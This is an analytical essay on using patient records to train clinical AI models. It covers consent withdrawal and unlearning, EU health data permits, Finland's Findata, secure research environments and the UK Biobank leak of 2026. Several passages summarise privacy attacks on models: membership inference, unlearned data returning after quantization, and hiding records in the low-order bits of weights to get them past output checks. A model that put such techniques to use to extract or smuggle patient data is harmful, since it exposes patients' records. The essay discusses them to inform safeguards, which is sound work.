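Suppose a patient agrees to the use of her record in 2025, a hospital trains a model on it in 2026, and she withdraws her consent in 2027. The hospital can exclude her record from all later data extracts if it still has the key linking her name to the code on her record. Removing her record from copies held elsewhere is harder, as UK Biobank found after researchers downloaded its data. Her withdrawal does not change the weights of the model trained in 2026.

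Under the GDPR, a patient's withdrawal of consent doesn't make earlier training on her records unlawful. Whether the hospital has to change the model depends partly on whether the model contains her personal data, which data protection authorities decide case by case. A regulator can also order a developer to destroy a model. In 2022 the US Federal Trade Commission made WW, formerly Weight Watchers, destroy algorithms built on data that its app had collected from children without their parents' permission. That order was a penalty for illegal data collection and did not involve a withdrawal of consent.

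When a patient withdraws her consent, the only sure way to remove her record's influence on a model is to retrain the model from scratch without it. This may take minutes for a small risk score, but for a large language model it can be far too expensive to do for each request. A hospital can reduce the cost by collecting withdrawals and applying them at the next planned update. Her record then continues to influence the current model for some months, which is a modest drawback if the hospital tells her in advance.

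Developers can remove a patient's data faster if they train a model in separate parts. In *Machine Unlearning* (2021), Bourtoule and colleagues split the training data into groups, trained a separate model on each and combined the models' predictions. To remove a patient, the developer retrains only the model for her group. The team also added each group's data in slices and saved the model after each one, so retraining could start from the last version saved before her record was added. On two fairly simple datasets, this made removal about 4.6 and 2.5 times faster than full retraining. If a patient has many scans or visits, all of those records have to be in the same group, or her withdrawal will require retraining several models.

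The saving disappears quickly when many people withdraw. With S groups and K withdrawals spread at random, the expected number of groups to retrain is

S × [1 − (1 − 1/S)^K]

With 20 groups, one withdrawal means retraining one group's model, ten mean retraining about eight, and 60 mean retraining about 19. The method suits a hospital that gets a few requests at a time, but it would hardly help after a public controversy, when many patients might withdraw at once. Splitting the data also weakens models for rare diseases. Hippisley-Cox and Coupland had data on about 2,800 liver cancers, and with 20 groups each model would train on only about 140.

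Approximate unlearning alters the finished model's weights to try to make it behave as if it had never been trained on a patient's record. A common method reverses the usual training step for that record, making the model worse at predicting it, while continuing to train on other records to preserve overall performance. This takes much less computation than retraining. But if the developer overdoes the reversal, the model becomes unusually bad at predicting the record, which can reveal that the patient was once in the training data.

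To test whether unlearning worked, researchers usually try membership inference attacks on the removed records. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations to Avoid a False Sense of Privacy* (Hayes et al., 2024) found that the usual tests were too easy to pass because they used the same attack on every record. Attacks tailored to each record were much more successful. Some unlearning methods protected some of the removed records but left others more exposed. They could also increase the privacy risk for patients whose records stayed in the training data, so one patient's withdrawal could harm another's privacy.

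Unlearned information can also come back. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang et al., 2025) tested language models that were supposed to have forgotten certain texts. When the unlearning method was designed to preserve general abilities, the models retained on average 21% of the knowledge they were meant to lose. That figure rose to 83% when the weights were stored with less precision, a routine step for running a model on cheaper hardware. These methods had changed the weights so little that rounding often undid the change.

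Neither team tested a clinical model, so the results may not carry over to hospitals. The failures are still a good reason not to accept a vendor's assurance that its model has unlearned a patient. The random labels that Stibbe and colleagues proposed for measuring memorisation might offer a better check, because an auditor could test whether the model still rated the right labels as more likely for patients who had withdrawn.

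Differential privacy with a small ε per patient would avoid some of the problem, because one person's withdrawal would make little difference to the model. However, the guarantee weakens as more people withdraw.

These remedies all depend on the developer still controlling the model. In *Health data research in an AI-enabled world*, medConfidential argues that a large model should stay inside the secure environment and that researchers should take out only the findings. This would rule out many useful products, but it would let the operator retrain or delete the model when patients withdraw. If a hospital plans to release the weights, it should tell patients, before they consent, that withdrawing will only keep their records out of future versions.

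## Permits issued by a public data body

Most patients whose records could train a model will neither sign a consent form nor register an objection. In the European Health Data Space, a health data access body will decide whether their records can be used. Each EU country must name at least one such body by 26 March 2027, and can either create a new authority or give the job to an existing one. Once the body issues a permit, hospitals must hand over the records covered by the permit. Only individual researchers and the smallest firms are exempt, unless national law includes them.

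Suppose a French company wants to train a model that finds lung cancer on chest X-rays. It needs old X-rays from hospitals in France and Finland, linked to the cancer diagnoses that doctors recorded later.

### Finding the data and applying

A company seeking a permit starts with a public catalogue. Each access body lists the datasets available in its country, with their source, scope and conditions of access, and an EU catalogue connects the national lists. Some datasets also have a quality label, which covers how complete the data are, which population they describe and whether anyone has examined them for bias.

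The label is compulsory for data collected with public funding. According to DG SANTE's *Frequently Asked Questions on the European Health Data Space* (2026), a non-binding guide from the European Commission's health department, this covers only funding meant for data collection. A public hospital that takes X-rays to treat patients doesn't need a label for them, so the data the company most wants may be the data it has the least information about. *User journeys in cross-European secondary use of health data* (Forster, Garcia Alvarez and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers in a pilot project for the new system had to ask data holders directly about quality and coverage, because most of the existing national catalogues they used lacked this information.

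The company can send one application for both countries, but each country's access body makes its own decision. The company must name everyone who would see the data, explain what it plans to do and who would benefit, and specify the records and years it needs. It also has to describe its safeguards, its computing needs and how long the work will take. If it wants pseudonymised data, it must explain why anonymous data wouldn't be enough and identify its legal basis under the GDPR.

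Companies from outside Europe can't always apply for a permit. According to KEI (2026), an applicant must be established in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), in a country that has joined the EU's data network, or in one that the EU recognises as giving European applicants similar access. An American developer could presumably apply through a European subsidiary.

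### The tests an application has to pass

Article 53 of the European Union's regulation lists the permitted purposes. Only public bodies, or contractors working for them, may use the data for public health monitoring, policymaking or official statistics. A company will normally apply under scientific research, which explicitly includes "training, testing and evaluation of algorithms". The research must contribute to public health or to the assessment of health technologies, or ensure high standards of quality and safety in care, medicines or medical devices. It must also aim to benefit users such as patients and doctors. The lung cancer model should easily meet these conditions, but they should rule out a model that predicts which patients will pay for cosmetic surgery.

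The access body then checks whether the company needs all the data it has requested, has a legal basis and the right expertise, and has planned adequate safeguards. It also considers national security and any ethics review that national law requires. It must refuse access to any data containing trade secrets that it can't adequately protect.

The access body must grant a permit if an application passes every test and refuse it if it fails any, although it can offer anonymous statistics instead. This rule protects applicants from arbitrary decisions. The body also can't turn down a lawful project just because most patients would dislike it, unless the project breaks a national ethical rule.

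Data minimisation, which limits the company to the data it needs, is probably the test that affects a model most. The access body must provide anonymous data if they are good enough. Otherwise it provides pseudonymised data, and only the access body or a trusted third party may hold the means of reversing the pseudonymisation.

Countries already interpret minimisation differently. Forster and colleagues studied the paths that lead to heart disease and stroke. In Norway, they had to change their request for detailed diagnosis codes and exact dates because these could identify patients. In France, they asked for data on the whole population and received a random sample of 12 million people. Both changes protect patients but can weaken a model, especially one that learns from the timing of events or predicts rare diseases. The lung cancer company could probably manage with less precise dates,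 but a smaller set of X-rays would leave out unusual tumours.

### How long it takes, what it costs and what the company owes

The access body has three months to decide on a complete application. The hospitals then have up to three months to supply the data, and the access body has two more to make the data available to the company. These limits add up to eight months, or 14 if the access body extends each of the first two periods by three months. It can also set a longer period for the last step.

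The permit specifies the data, the purpose, the people who may see the records, the fees and any special conditions. The company can work on the records only in a secure processing environment. A permit can last up to ten years and can be extended once, for up to ten more. The data in the environment must be deleted within six months of the permit's expiry. The access body may keep the formula for recreating the dataset if the company asks it to.

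Fees can cover the cost of assessing the application and preparing the data, including the hospitals' costs. The access body must give an estimate before it issues the permit, and the company can withdraw then and pay only for work already done. Countries may charge less to universities, public bodies and very small firms. Because fees depend on these costs and not on what the model earns, they give the health service no share of the profits.

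The company must publish its results within 18 months of finishing its work on the data, although the access body can allow longer. It is unclear from Article 61 whether the company must publish the model's weights or only a report on how well the model works. The second reading seems more likely, since few companies would apply if they had to give their product away. The company may also have trouble getting the weights out of the secure environment, because users can download only non-personal data and the model can't leave if its weights might reveal patients' details.

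If the company breaks the rules, the access body can revoke its permit and exclude it from the system for up to five years. It can also fine the company up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches such as using data outside the terms of the permit. The maximum rises to €20 million or 4% of turnover for using data for a prohibited purpose, taking personal data out of the secure environment, trying to re-identify patients or ignoring an enforcement measure.

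Neither list of fines covers failing to publish results. An access body could exclude a company that kept its results secret, but apparently could fine the company only if it then ignored the exclusion or another measure. Exclusion is a weak penalty for a company that has finished its model and doesn't need more data.

### When the model outlives the permit

A permit governs the use of records for a limited period, but a company may sell and improve the model for much longer. If it wants to retrain the model every year on new X-rays, it needs a new permit each time. DG SANTE explains that only public bodies can get a permit that includes regular updates. Under the standard time limits, each new batch of data could take eight months to arrive. However, patients would benefit because each new batch would leave out people who had opted out since the last one.

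The company can avoid the access body by training the model further on data it gets from hospitals by contract. It would still have to comply with the GDPR. But the access body that approved the original training would have no role in approving the new training, even though the model would still benefit from the records that body had released.

Selling the model outside the EU is easier to reconcile with the permit. The purposes in Article 53 don't require the patients who benefit to be European, and the list of prohibited uses doesn't stop a company from exporting its product. The regulation has separate rules on sending non-personal health data abroad when someone might still re-identify people from it, and these could affect a model that has memorised records. If the weights are anonymous, a hospital in Texas can probably buy the model. European patients may feel that they have subsidised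 the model, though a product for a rare disease may be worth developing only if it can also be sold abroad.

Article 54 of the European Health Data Space Regulation prohibits using data obtained through a permit to set someone's insurance premiums, refuse them cover or treat them unfavourably in a job offer. A French company that used Finnish patient records obtained this way to build a tool for pricing life insurance would clearly break this rule. The article also prohibits using the data for advertising or to develop harmful or addictive products.

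Suppose the company trains a general model of patients' future health in good faith, to help doctors with diagnosis, and an insurer buys it three years later. The insurer runs the model on its own customers' records and raises the premiums of those likely to get cancer. On a narrow reading, Article 54 doesn't apply, because the insurer is using its own records and a finished product, and has never held any data from the access body. A broader reading would treat the model as a way of using the original patients' records, whoever runs it. The narrow reading fits the wording better, since the article refers to processing data obtained through a permit, but it would let a company sell a model for uses that are prohibited to the company itself.

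The company's intentions when it trained the model would also matter. If emails showed that it already planned to sell to insurers, the access body could argue that the company had processed the records for a prohibited purpose. Without such evidence, that would be difficult to prove.

Access bodies could reduce this problem by using their power to add special conditions to a permit. They could require the company to ban the use of its model for insurance pricing in every licence it sells, and to stop supplying customers who break the ban. Nobody has tested whether such a condition would still bind the company after the permit expired. The condition would also do little once the company had published the model's weights.

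### The timetable and the missing details

Companies will be able to apply for most kinds of data from 26 March 2029. They will have to wait until 26 March 2031 for genetic and other molecular data, clinical trial data, data from research cohorts, and data on social, environmental and behavioural influences on health. The lung cancer company could therefore apply for X-rays and diagnoses in 2029, but not for patients' genetic data until 2031. Countries outside the EU can't join its data network, HealthData@EU, under the regulation's third-country provision until March 2035.

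Many practical details depend on implementing acts, detailed rules that the Commission adopts under the regulation. By 26 March 2027 it must adopt acts on application and permit forms, secure environments, dataset descriptions, quality labels and the HealthData@EU network. It published a draft of the HealthData@EU act on 1 September 2026 and accepted comments until 29 September, according to Europalov's *Europeisk helsedataområde (EHDS)* (2026), a Norwegian page that tracks EU legislation. The draft covers the technical rules for the network and a tool that access bodies will use to tell each other about penalties.

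The regulation requires the Commission to set common principles for fees but gives no deadline. The Commission's guidelines on enforcement aren't due until March 2032, three years after the first applications, so access bodies may at first punish the same breach differently.

### Finland's experience with a permit authority

Finland passed a similar law in 2019 and created a permit authority called Findata, which handles requests for data held by several organisations or by private providers. Quantify Research's *Quantify leads with most Findata permits issued in 2024* (2025) summarises the authority's annual review. In 2024, Findata received 316 applications and made 340 decisions, and the median decision took 82 days. It granted 114 new permits and 183 amendments to existing permits, so much of its work was on projects it had already approved.

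A median of 82 days would meet the EU's three-month limit, but researchers then have to wait for the data. The University of Eastern Finland's *Act on the Secondary Use of Health and Social Data*, a guide for its researchers, estimates that Findata takes three to six months after its decision to compile the records. It advises researchers to allow at least six to 12 months before starting their analysis.

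The guide also lists Findata's prices. A permit costs €800 to €3,000, processing costs €115 an hour and the secure environment costs at least €141 a month. A project with the most expensive permit, 40 hours of processing and a year in the environment would therefore cost

3,000 + (40 × 115) + (12 × 141) = €9,292

before paying the organisations that supply the data. This is little for a company but a lot for a hospital doctor with no grant.

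Technical and legal limits would be a bigger problem for the French company than the price. Findata's own service doesn't support high-performance computing and can't combine its data with research image datasets, so the company would have to train its model in another approved environment. Finnish law also allows only aggregated statistics for "development and innovation", so the company would have to qualify as doing scientific research to get individual records. The EU's rules will be broader because they count product development as research. Findata has still supported some work of this kind. ICT&health's *Finnish success formula for secure data sharing in healthcare* describes a team at the research institute VTT that used Finnish health data to develop a way of recognising strokes quickly.

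Many researchers blame the law for holding back their work. In *European health regulations reduce registry-based research*, Brück, Sanmark and colleagues (2024) cite a 2021 survey of 430 doctors, in which 79% said that getting a permit had become more complex and 42% said they had not started a study because of the problems. From the trend in permits before the law, the researchers also predicted that four university hospitals would have granted about 587 permits in 2023. The hospitals granted 234. After adding about 78 Findata permits, the researchers estimated that the total was 46.9% below the prediction.

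That estimate is probably too high. A Findata permit covered 2.2 to 2.6 university hospitals on average. Brück and colleagues adjusted for this in their chart of yearly totals, but not in the 46.9% estimate, which counts each Findata permit once. If each one replaced a separate permit from every hospital it covered, the fall would be about 26% to 31%. Researchers may also have applied for fewer but larger permits, as Brück and colleagues acknowledge, and the pandemic began just as the law took effect. The number of permits probably did fall substantially, but Brück and colleagues aren't justified in claiming to have confirmed that the law was the cause.

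The study also does not show that a central authority was the main problem, because hospitals could still approve studies that used only their own data, and they issued fewer permits too. Some of those studies may have moved to Findata, but the law also introduced new costs and requirements for everyone, including the use of audited computing environments. All nine approved environments were in Finland, which made it hard to combine Finnish data with records from abroad.

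Finland has since relaxed the system. Eduskunta's *Betänkande ShUB 15/2025 rd* (2025), a parliamentary committee report, records complaints that central processing was rigid. Most of the reform took effect on 1 May 2026. Applicants who want data from several public organisations can now either send one application to Findata or apply to each organisation separately. Findata can also allow researchers to use a secure environment abroad. Since 1 January, the law has not applied to clinical trials at all, a change that Fimea's *Amendments to the Act on the Secondary Use* (2025) announced.

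The committee heard that companies particularly valued the central service, because one application was more efficient than several. It also heard that separate applications could be unfair to patients, who might have to file an objection with each organisation that held their records. The committee wanted the government to consider a national service for objections, but the reform did not create one.

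According to *The reform of the Finnish Act on the Secondary Use*, by the law firm Dittmar & Indrenius, researchers are now responsible for anonymizing their own results before taking them out of the secure environment. This change may not last, because from 2029 EU rules will require the access body to review what users download.

### France and the United Kingdom

France opened its Health Data Hub in 2019 as a single entry point for researchers, but the Hub doesn't decide on applications alone. A scientific and ethics committee gives an opinion on the project, which also needs authorisation from the data protection authority, the CNIL, unless it follows a standard procedure that the CNIL has already approved. These reviews give patients an independent check, but applicants have to satisfy more than one body.

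Forster and colleagues got a smaller French sample because of data minimisation and because reviewers considered the secure environment unsuitable. It had foreign owners, which the reviewers thought increased the risk of a data breach. This concern was familiar in France, where the Hub had faced years of legal challenges for building its own platform on Microsoft's cloud. One project isn't enough to judge how well the Hub usually performs.

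Other countries had delays too. When the pilot began in 2022, researchers in the four countries could expect to wait about six months for a permit and another six for the data. Some teams got access only after 18 months, which left them less than six months for the analysis. They also struggled to get enough computing power to train their models. To save time, they had written and tested their code on mock data while they waited, and a company could do the same.

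In April 2025 the UK government and Wellcome, a charity that funds medical research, announced a Health Data Research Service with up to £600 million. They described it as a single place where researchers could get secure access to national health data. The announcement did not create an authority with the powers of an EU access body, which can order a hospital to supply records and fine those who break the rules, and has to apply tests set out in law.

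A good service could shorten the wait without a new permit law, especially by preparing commonly used datasets in advance. But if GPs, hospitals and NHS England keep their separate powers to approve projects, the service can only coordinate their decisions. That division of powers contributed to the dispute over Foresight. If the service takes over those decisions, patients will need to know what tests it applies and how to challenge its decisions.

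### Whether one decision is worth the wait

A permit would have settled much of the argument over Foresight before training began. The team would have had to describe the model and its purpose in an application, and one authority would have had to accept or reject that description. EU access bodies must publish their permits and refusals with reasons, and people whose rights or interests are affected can complain. An authority could still approve a vague purpose or believe an applicant too easily, but everyone would know which authority was responsible.

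One drawback of permits is delay, but the Finnish figures suggest that deciding on an application takes less time than preparing the data. Without permits, somebody would still have to extract the records, link them and replace the names with codes. Governments could therefore save more time by paying for staff and ready-made datasets than by weakening the tests for a permit. For a commercial model that needs records from many hospitals, a single central decision may even be faster than separate decisions by each hospital, which is why Finnish companies wanted to keep the central route.

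The case is weaker for a doctor who wants to test a simple risk score on one hospital's patients. The EU's rules allow a lighter procedure for such requests. A country can designate a hospital as a trusted data holder, which assesses applications for its own data and recommends a decision within two months. The access body then has two months to make the final decision. This keeps one authority responsible and reduces the access body's work, but it may not shorten the doctor's wait, because the combined limit is four months and the ordinary limit is three.

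Every two years, access bodies will have to report the average time from application to access. Brück and colleagues had to rely on permit counts and a projected trend, which are a poor substitute for data on how long researchers waited before and after the law. Other countries can avoid that problem if they start recording waiting times before March 2029.

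## Secure environments that keep the records inside

A permit limits what a company may do with patient records, but the limits are hard to enforce once the company has its own copy. Someone can copy the files again, use them for another project or forget to delete them. In a trusted research environment, the company never gets a copy. Its engineers work on the records inside the environment and take out only their results.

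### The Five Safes

British operators usually describe their safeguards under five headings, known as the Five Safes. According to UK Biobank, the UK's Office for National Statistics published a version with four headings in 2003, and the fifth came later. "Safe people" means the operator vets and trains users, and "safe projects" means somebody has approved their project. "Safe data" means the operator removes names and any detail the project doesn't need. "Safe settings" refers to a computing system that stops users from copying records out of it, and "safe outputs" refers to a check on everything they want to take away.

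Our Future Health's *The 5 principles that keep our volunteers’ data safe* describes how this large British research programme applies the five principles. The programme reviews researchers, their organisations and the countries they work in, and an independent board decides on each project. Results leave through an airlock, a holding area where files wait for approval.

The controls can partly make up for one another. If users can't bring in voter lists or newspaper archives to match against the records, the operator can more safely leave in exact dates, which many models need. But those dates increase the risk to patients if another control fails and the records get out.

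The Five Safes framework provides headings without setting a standard for meeting them. One operator may interpret "safe outputs" as inspecting every file before release, and another as reading users' papers after publication, yet both can say they follow the framework.

### From login to airlock

Suppose an engineer at the French lung cancer company has a permit and wants to train the model. She logs in with her own account and a code from her phone. Her laptop shows the screen of a computer inside the environment, but she can't copy text or files to her own machine. The computer inside also has no open connection to the internet. On it she finds the X-rays and a table of diagnoses, with codes in place of names. If she needs her own software, she asks the operator to import it, because an outside program could carry a virus or a list of names to match against the patients.

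She trains the model over several weeks while the system records what she does. At the end she wants to take out a table of results and the model's weights. She puts both in the airlock with a note explaining what they contain. A checker from outside her project examines them and may release them, refuse, or ask for changes.

The European Union's regulation on health data makes much of this compulsory for records released under a permit. Under Article 73, only people named in the permit may enter the secure processing environment, each with an individual identity. The operator must keep logs for verifying and auditing what users did, and must retain the access logs for at least a year. Access bodies must arrange regular audits of the environments, including by outsiders.

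The article has no rule on how the ban on downloading personal data applies to a trained model, so an access body has to decide for itself whether the weights are anonymous. TEHDAS2, the EU-funded project behind the guideline on opt-outs, has also drafted guidance on secure processing environments. That guidance isn't binding, so an access body can use it to judge a model but not to authorise the export of one that contains personal data.

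### Checking a table

Checkers have clear rules for tables. Suppose the engineer's table shows that the model missed 47 cancers at one hospital, of which 29 were in patients over 70, 17 in patients aged 50 to 70 and one in a patient under 50. Anyone who knows that a particular young woman had an X-ray there might guess that the missed cancer was hers. Operators therefore set a minimum count, often five or ten, and the checker hides any smaller number.

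If a table splits 47 patients into groups of 29, 17 and 1, hiding the 1 isn't enough, because a reader can subtract the other two counts from the total. UK Biobank advises its researchers to round counts to a base of at least five and to calculate totals from the rounded numbers. Rounded to the nearest five, the counts would be 30, 15 and 0, with a total of 45, so subtraction would no longer reveal the 1.

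A harder problem is that two harmless tables can reveal something together. If one table shows 212 patients with HIV aged 18 or over and a later one shows 211 aged 19 or over, exactly one patient with HIV is 18. The checker therefore has to know what the operator has already released, perhaps to another team. Checking takes skill and time, but a person can still go through every cell and apply the rule.

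### Why a model is harder to check

Some models are nearly as easy to check as a table. A simple risk score might have 20 numbers estimated from a million patients, and each number is a kind of average. A decision tree sorts patients by a series of questions, and the checker can count the patients on each branch. A branch with one patient is as risky as a table cell with a count of one.

Releasing some models from a secure environment would also release patient records. A nearest-neighbour model, for example, has to contain past patients' records because it makes each prediction by looking up the most similar patients.

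A neural network is difficult to check. It may have a hundred million weights, and training on each patient changes many of them slightly. No weight belongs to any one patient, so a checker has no patient count to compare against a minimum. The network may still have memorised some patients' records, and the checker can't find them by looking at the weights.

A user can also hide records in a model on purpose. *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much* (Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov, 2017) showed that a user can store training data in the last binary digits of a model's weights with little loss of accuracy. One byte hidden in each of 100 million weights would add up to 100 megabytes. That is 200 bytes for each of 500,000 patients, enough for a person's age, sex and a few dozen diagnosis codes.

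### What the operator can do with a finished model

One response is to attack the model before releasing it. Jefferson, Liley and colleagues found that trusted research environments had no mature way of dealing with trained models, so they published recommendations in the *GRAIMATTER Green Paper* in 2022. Some of the same researchers built SACRO-ML, a free software package for checking trained models. It warns users during training if they choose risky settings, such as letting a decision tree create very small branches. It also runs simulated attacks on the finished model, including attempts to work out who was in the training data and to infer facts about them.

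To run such a test, the operator needs the records used in training and similar records that were not used. The operator therefore has to know from the start that a team hopes to export a model, so that it can set some records aside. If the attack can distinguish the two groups of records, the operator can refuse to release the model or ask for a simpler one.

These tests are much better than reading the weights, but an average score can look safe even when a few patients are badly exposed. Knolle and colleagues found such patients by training 200 versions of each model. That is easy for a small risk score but impractical for a large language model, whose weights are also the hardest for the operator to read.

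The tests also look for accidental memorisation and could easily miss records that a user hid deliberately. To guard against this, the operator's staff could inspect the training code and run it themselves. They could also round the model's weights, which would destroy anything stored in the last digits but not data hidden in other ways.

When a model is trained with differential privacy, staff can check the code, the amount of noise and the resulting value of epsilon, which is easier than searching the weights for traces of patients. This works only if epsilon is small, and a small epsilon may reduce accuracy too much when the dataset is small.

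The operator can also keep the model inside the environment and let people send it queries. It can then limit the number of queries, return only "recall" or "don't recall" instead of an exact probability, and cut off anyone who seems to be testing for particular patients. These restrictions make attacks harder but not impossible, because membership inference needs only the model's answers. The operator would also have to run the model for hospitals. A hospital in Lyon that wants to use the lung cancer model would have to send each new X-ray to the environment and wait for an answer, including at night and at weekends, and research environments seldom offer that kind of service.

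The strictest option is to export only findings, such as which features of an X-ray predicted cancer and how accurate the model was. This is what medConfidential wants for large models, and it works well when the purpose is to learn about a disease.

Different models need different rules. A checker can approve a short risk score by reading it. For a neural network trained on the general population, attack tests and some added noise may be enough. If everyone in the training data has HIV, there is a strong case for keeping the model inside the secure environment.

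### Not enough computing power inside

Operators designed many secure environments for statistics, which need far less computing power than a large model. Training a neural network of this kind takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for each token of data. Suppose a model has a billion weights and processes 1.7 trillion tokens, as many as the largest Comet model did. That comes to

6 × 10⁹ × 1.7 × 10¹² ≈ 10²² operations

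A modern graphics processor that sustains 400 trillion operations a second would need about 295 days. A cluster of 64 could finish in under five days, but a hospital or national environment has to buy or rent the cluster and keep it secure. Several teams may also want to use it in the same week.

Clinical AI models can be trained inside a secure environment, as the Foresight team did in NHS England's, but some environments, such as Findata's own, don't support high-performance computing.

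A shortage of computing power in a secure environment can become a security problem, because some work then has to be done outside it. When UK Biobank moved its users to a secure platform in 2024, the platform couldn't handle some kinds of image analysis and other very large computations. After imaging researchers objected, UK Biobank created exemptions from the ban on downloads. In June 2026, about 200 institutions had exemptions and held data outside the platform.

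### Twelve years of downloads at UK Biobank

UK Biobank recruited its volunteers between 2006 and 2010 and opened to researchers in 2012. Its oversight committee's report of June 2026 describes how access worked. UK Biobank checked the researchers and their project, their institution signed a contract, and the researchers downloaded pseudonymised data to their own computers. They promised to keep the data secure, not to share them, and to delete them when the project ended, normally after three years. By mid-2024 UK Biobank had sent data to more than 4,000 projects in this way.

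The contract depended on tens of thousands of people being careful. Scientific journals often require researchers to publish the code behind their results, and some researchers uploaded participants' data along with the code. Most of these leaks were on GitHub, a website for sharing software. UK Biobank tries to get such files removed, but someone may already have copied them. About 700 institutions also failed to confirm that they had deleted the data after their contracts ended.

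UK Biobank opened its secure platform to all researchers in 2021, mainly because whole genomes were too large to send out. The genomes could never leave the platform, but researchers could still download most other data. In mid-2024 UK Biobank made the platform the default for everyone and marked all the files it supplied as non-downloadable.

Researchers still needed to take out their results, so the platform let them download files they had made themselves. There was no check on whether these files contained participants' records. The rules forbade downloading records, and compulsory training reminded users of this, but a user could still copy records into a new file and download it.

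Critics had noticed the lack of output checks before anyone publicly exploited it. In March 2026, medConfidential's *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (2026) observed that the platform was "seemingly without output checking" and that nobody independent had assessed it against the Five Safes. UK Biobank had already agreed with NHS England and the government in 2025 to keep GP records off the platform until it had such checks, and it was preparing to buy an automated system.

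### Three listings on a Chinese marketplace

On 14 April 2026 an anonymous researcher warned UK Biobank that its data were for sale on Xianyu, a Chinese consumer marketplace owned by Alibaba. Staff looked through more than 160 listings. Most offered help with analysis, or statistics that anyone can download for free, but three seemed to offer participants' records.

One seller advertised records on all 500,000 participants, including their diagnoses. UK Biobank traced the data to a project at the Second Xiangya Hospital. The lead researcher there said that a postgraduate who wasn't registered on the project had used a colleague's login, exported the data and put them up for sale. UK Biobank traced another listing to Tongji Hospital, where the lead researcher gave a similar explanation, saying that a temporary employee had used a registered researcher's account.

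Nobody has fully explained the remaining listing. A screenshot in it showed participant codes that UK Biobank had issued to a project at Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital. The hospital obtained details of the dataset from the seller and said the dataset wasn't its own. UK Biobank then found that the dataset matched one supplied to a project led by a hospital in Shanghai, but UK Biobank couldn't explain how the Beijing codes had ended up in the listing.

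UK Biobank could trace a few rows in a screenshot because it can match their codes to the project that received the data. Other data holders could copy this cheap safeguard, although it helps only after a leak.

Alibaba removed the listings, and UK Biobank believes that nobody bought the data. That is uncertain, because much of the account comes from the institutions where the leaks happened and UK Biobank couldn't verify it. A contractor working for UK Biobank did obtain a sample from one of the listings. The independent expert who advised the committee noted that UK Biobank's own monitoring had missed all three listings, and that it might never have found out about them without the tip-off.

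A minister told the House of Commons that this was not a cyber-attack but a "legitimate download" by an accredited organisation. In a Lords debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *UK Biobank Data* (2026), a speaker replied that that was exactly the problem, and refused to blame a few wrongdoers when the platform had allowed the download. The minister's description was also too generous, because although the hospitals were accredited, the people who took the data in two of the cases were not, and the rules barred everyone from exporting participants' records.

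### Closure, recommendations and a slow reopening

UK Biobank closed the platform on 23 April at the government's request, interrupting analyses that were in progress. It banned the institutions it held responsible from further access. It initially told its researchers to expect the platform back in early May.

The oversight committee made nine recommendations in June, and the board accepted them all. The two that matter most for this kind of leak are to check everything that leaves the platform and to get researchers to delete the copies they already hold, with audits of some of them. UK Biobank is also to commission an outside security review, set up its own security team and re-examine how it approves researchers. It should alert a board committee within 24 hours of an incident and be able to contact every participant on the same day. It is also to commission research into re-identification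 and reconsider how much risk it is willing to take.

UK Biobank estimates that checking outputs by hand on this scale would take more than 80 full-time staff, so it wants an automated system that uses AI to decide which files are safe. The system is due in early 2027 according to the report's summary, but between April and June according to its detailed timetable.

It isn't clear how the system will deal with trained models. The committee saw a "reasonable prospect" that someone could prompt a model trained on participants' data into reproducing that data. It asked for a faster review of that risk but set no rule for releasing models.

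UK Biobank then planned to let researchers back in stages from September. Collins (2026), in *UKB-RAP*, wrote that they would not be able to download anything at first. Later in the year, staff would check a limited number of outputs by hand, and the automated system would follow. UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?* added three conditions: outside experts had to confirm that the platform was secure, the public bodies that supply health records had to be satisfied, and institutions had to show that they had deleted data from finished projects.

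The September date passed. On 22 October the chief executive announced that an independent security firm had cleared the platform, but UK Biobank was still waiting for approval from the government and the bodies that control the health records, as Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) reported in November. On 26 November the University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) invited researchers to discuss the "staged reopening" and what they could take off the platform. The invitation suggests the reopening was under way or close, but gives no date on which anyone regained access.

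The ICO made two enquiries. One concerned the incident, which UK Biobank had reported on 17 April. In the other, the ICO's criminal investigators looked at whether someone outside UK Biobank had committed an offence under section 170 of the Data Protection Act 2018, which covers taking or disclosing personal data without the controller's consent. The committee's report, dated 1 June, gives no outcome for either enquiry. The offence applies only to personal data, so prosecutors would have to show that records without names still count as personal.

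### What went wrong, and what did not

UK Biobank had said for years that it followed the Five Safes. Its interpretation, set out in an annex to the committee's report, was that "safe outputs" meant that it reviewed researchers' publications. This review might catch a table with very small numbers in a journal article, but it couldn't catch a file that a user downloaded and sold without publishing anything. "Safe settings" originally meant a contract with strict security requirements, which made sense in 2012, when the software for today's secure environments didn't exist.

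HDR UK's *How to strengthen health data research following the UK Biobank incident* concludes that the platform improved the settings while output checks "lagged behind best practice", and that most secure environments for health data use an airlock. HDR UK promotes health data research, so it has an interest in presenting the failure as an exception, but the committee's account supports its diagnosis. An airlock would very probably have stopped the file, whoever had logged in, because a file with a row for each participant is the easiest kind for a checker to recognise.

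The borrowed logins were also a weakness. A second login code doesn't help much if a registered researcher will share it with a colleague. Still, an unregistered student who could only view the records would have done far less harm than one who could download and sell them.

The GitHub leaks are different because those researchers were working with downloaded copies. These leaks are evidence against sending out copies of data. If the records had stayed inside a platform with output checks, the researchers would have had no data files on their computers to upload by mistake.

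The case shows what can happen when a secure environment lacks output checks, one of its five controls. It doesn't show how often environments with all five succeed or fail. The committee is too confident when it writes that such an incident "should no longer be possible" once the checks are in place. That is probably right for a plain table, but a determined user could still photograph the screen or hide records in a model.

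A disease researcher quoted by the Science Media Centre thought the committee's report struck the right balance, because treating every researcher as a risk would hold back the science. medConfidential (2026) criticised the report for not telling anyone that the detailed health data, questionnaires and genetic summaries had "all leaked". The claim that they all leaked goes further than the published evidence. One seller offered records on every participant, but UK Biobank saw only samples of those records, and whole genomes could never be downloaded.

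### Who checks the custodian

Critics also object, more fundamentally, that nearly all of the controls in the Five Safes restrain researchers, while the organisation that holds the data decides which people, projects and outputs count as safe. Nothing in the framework stops that organisation from making bad decisions.

UK Biobank, for example, chose to treat a review of publications as an output check, and no outsider had to approve that choice. medConfidential's *The consolidated list of unanswered questions for UK Biobank* (2026) reports that the chief executive invited the group to examine UK Biobank's processes in 2023, then immediately withdrew his cooperation. An organisation is under little outside control if it can end an inspection whenever it likes.

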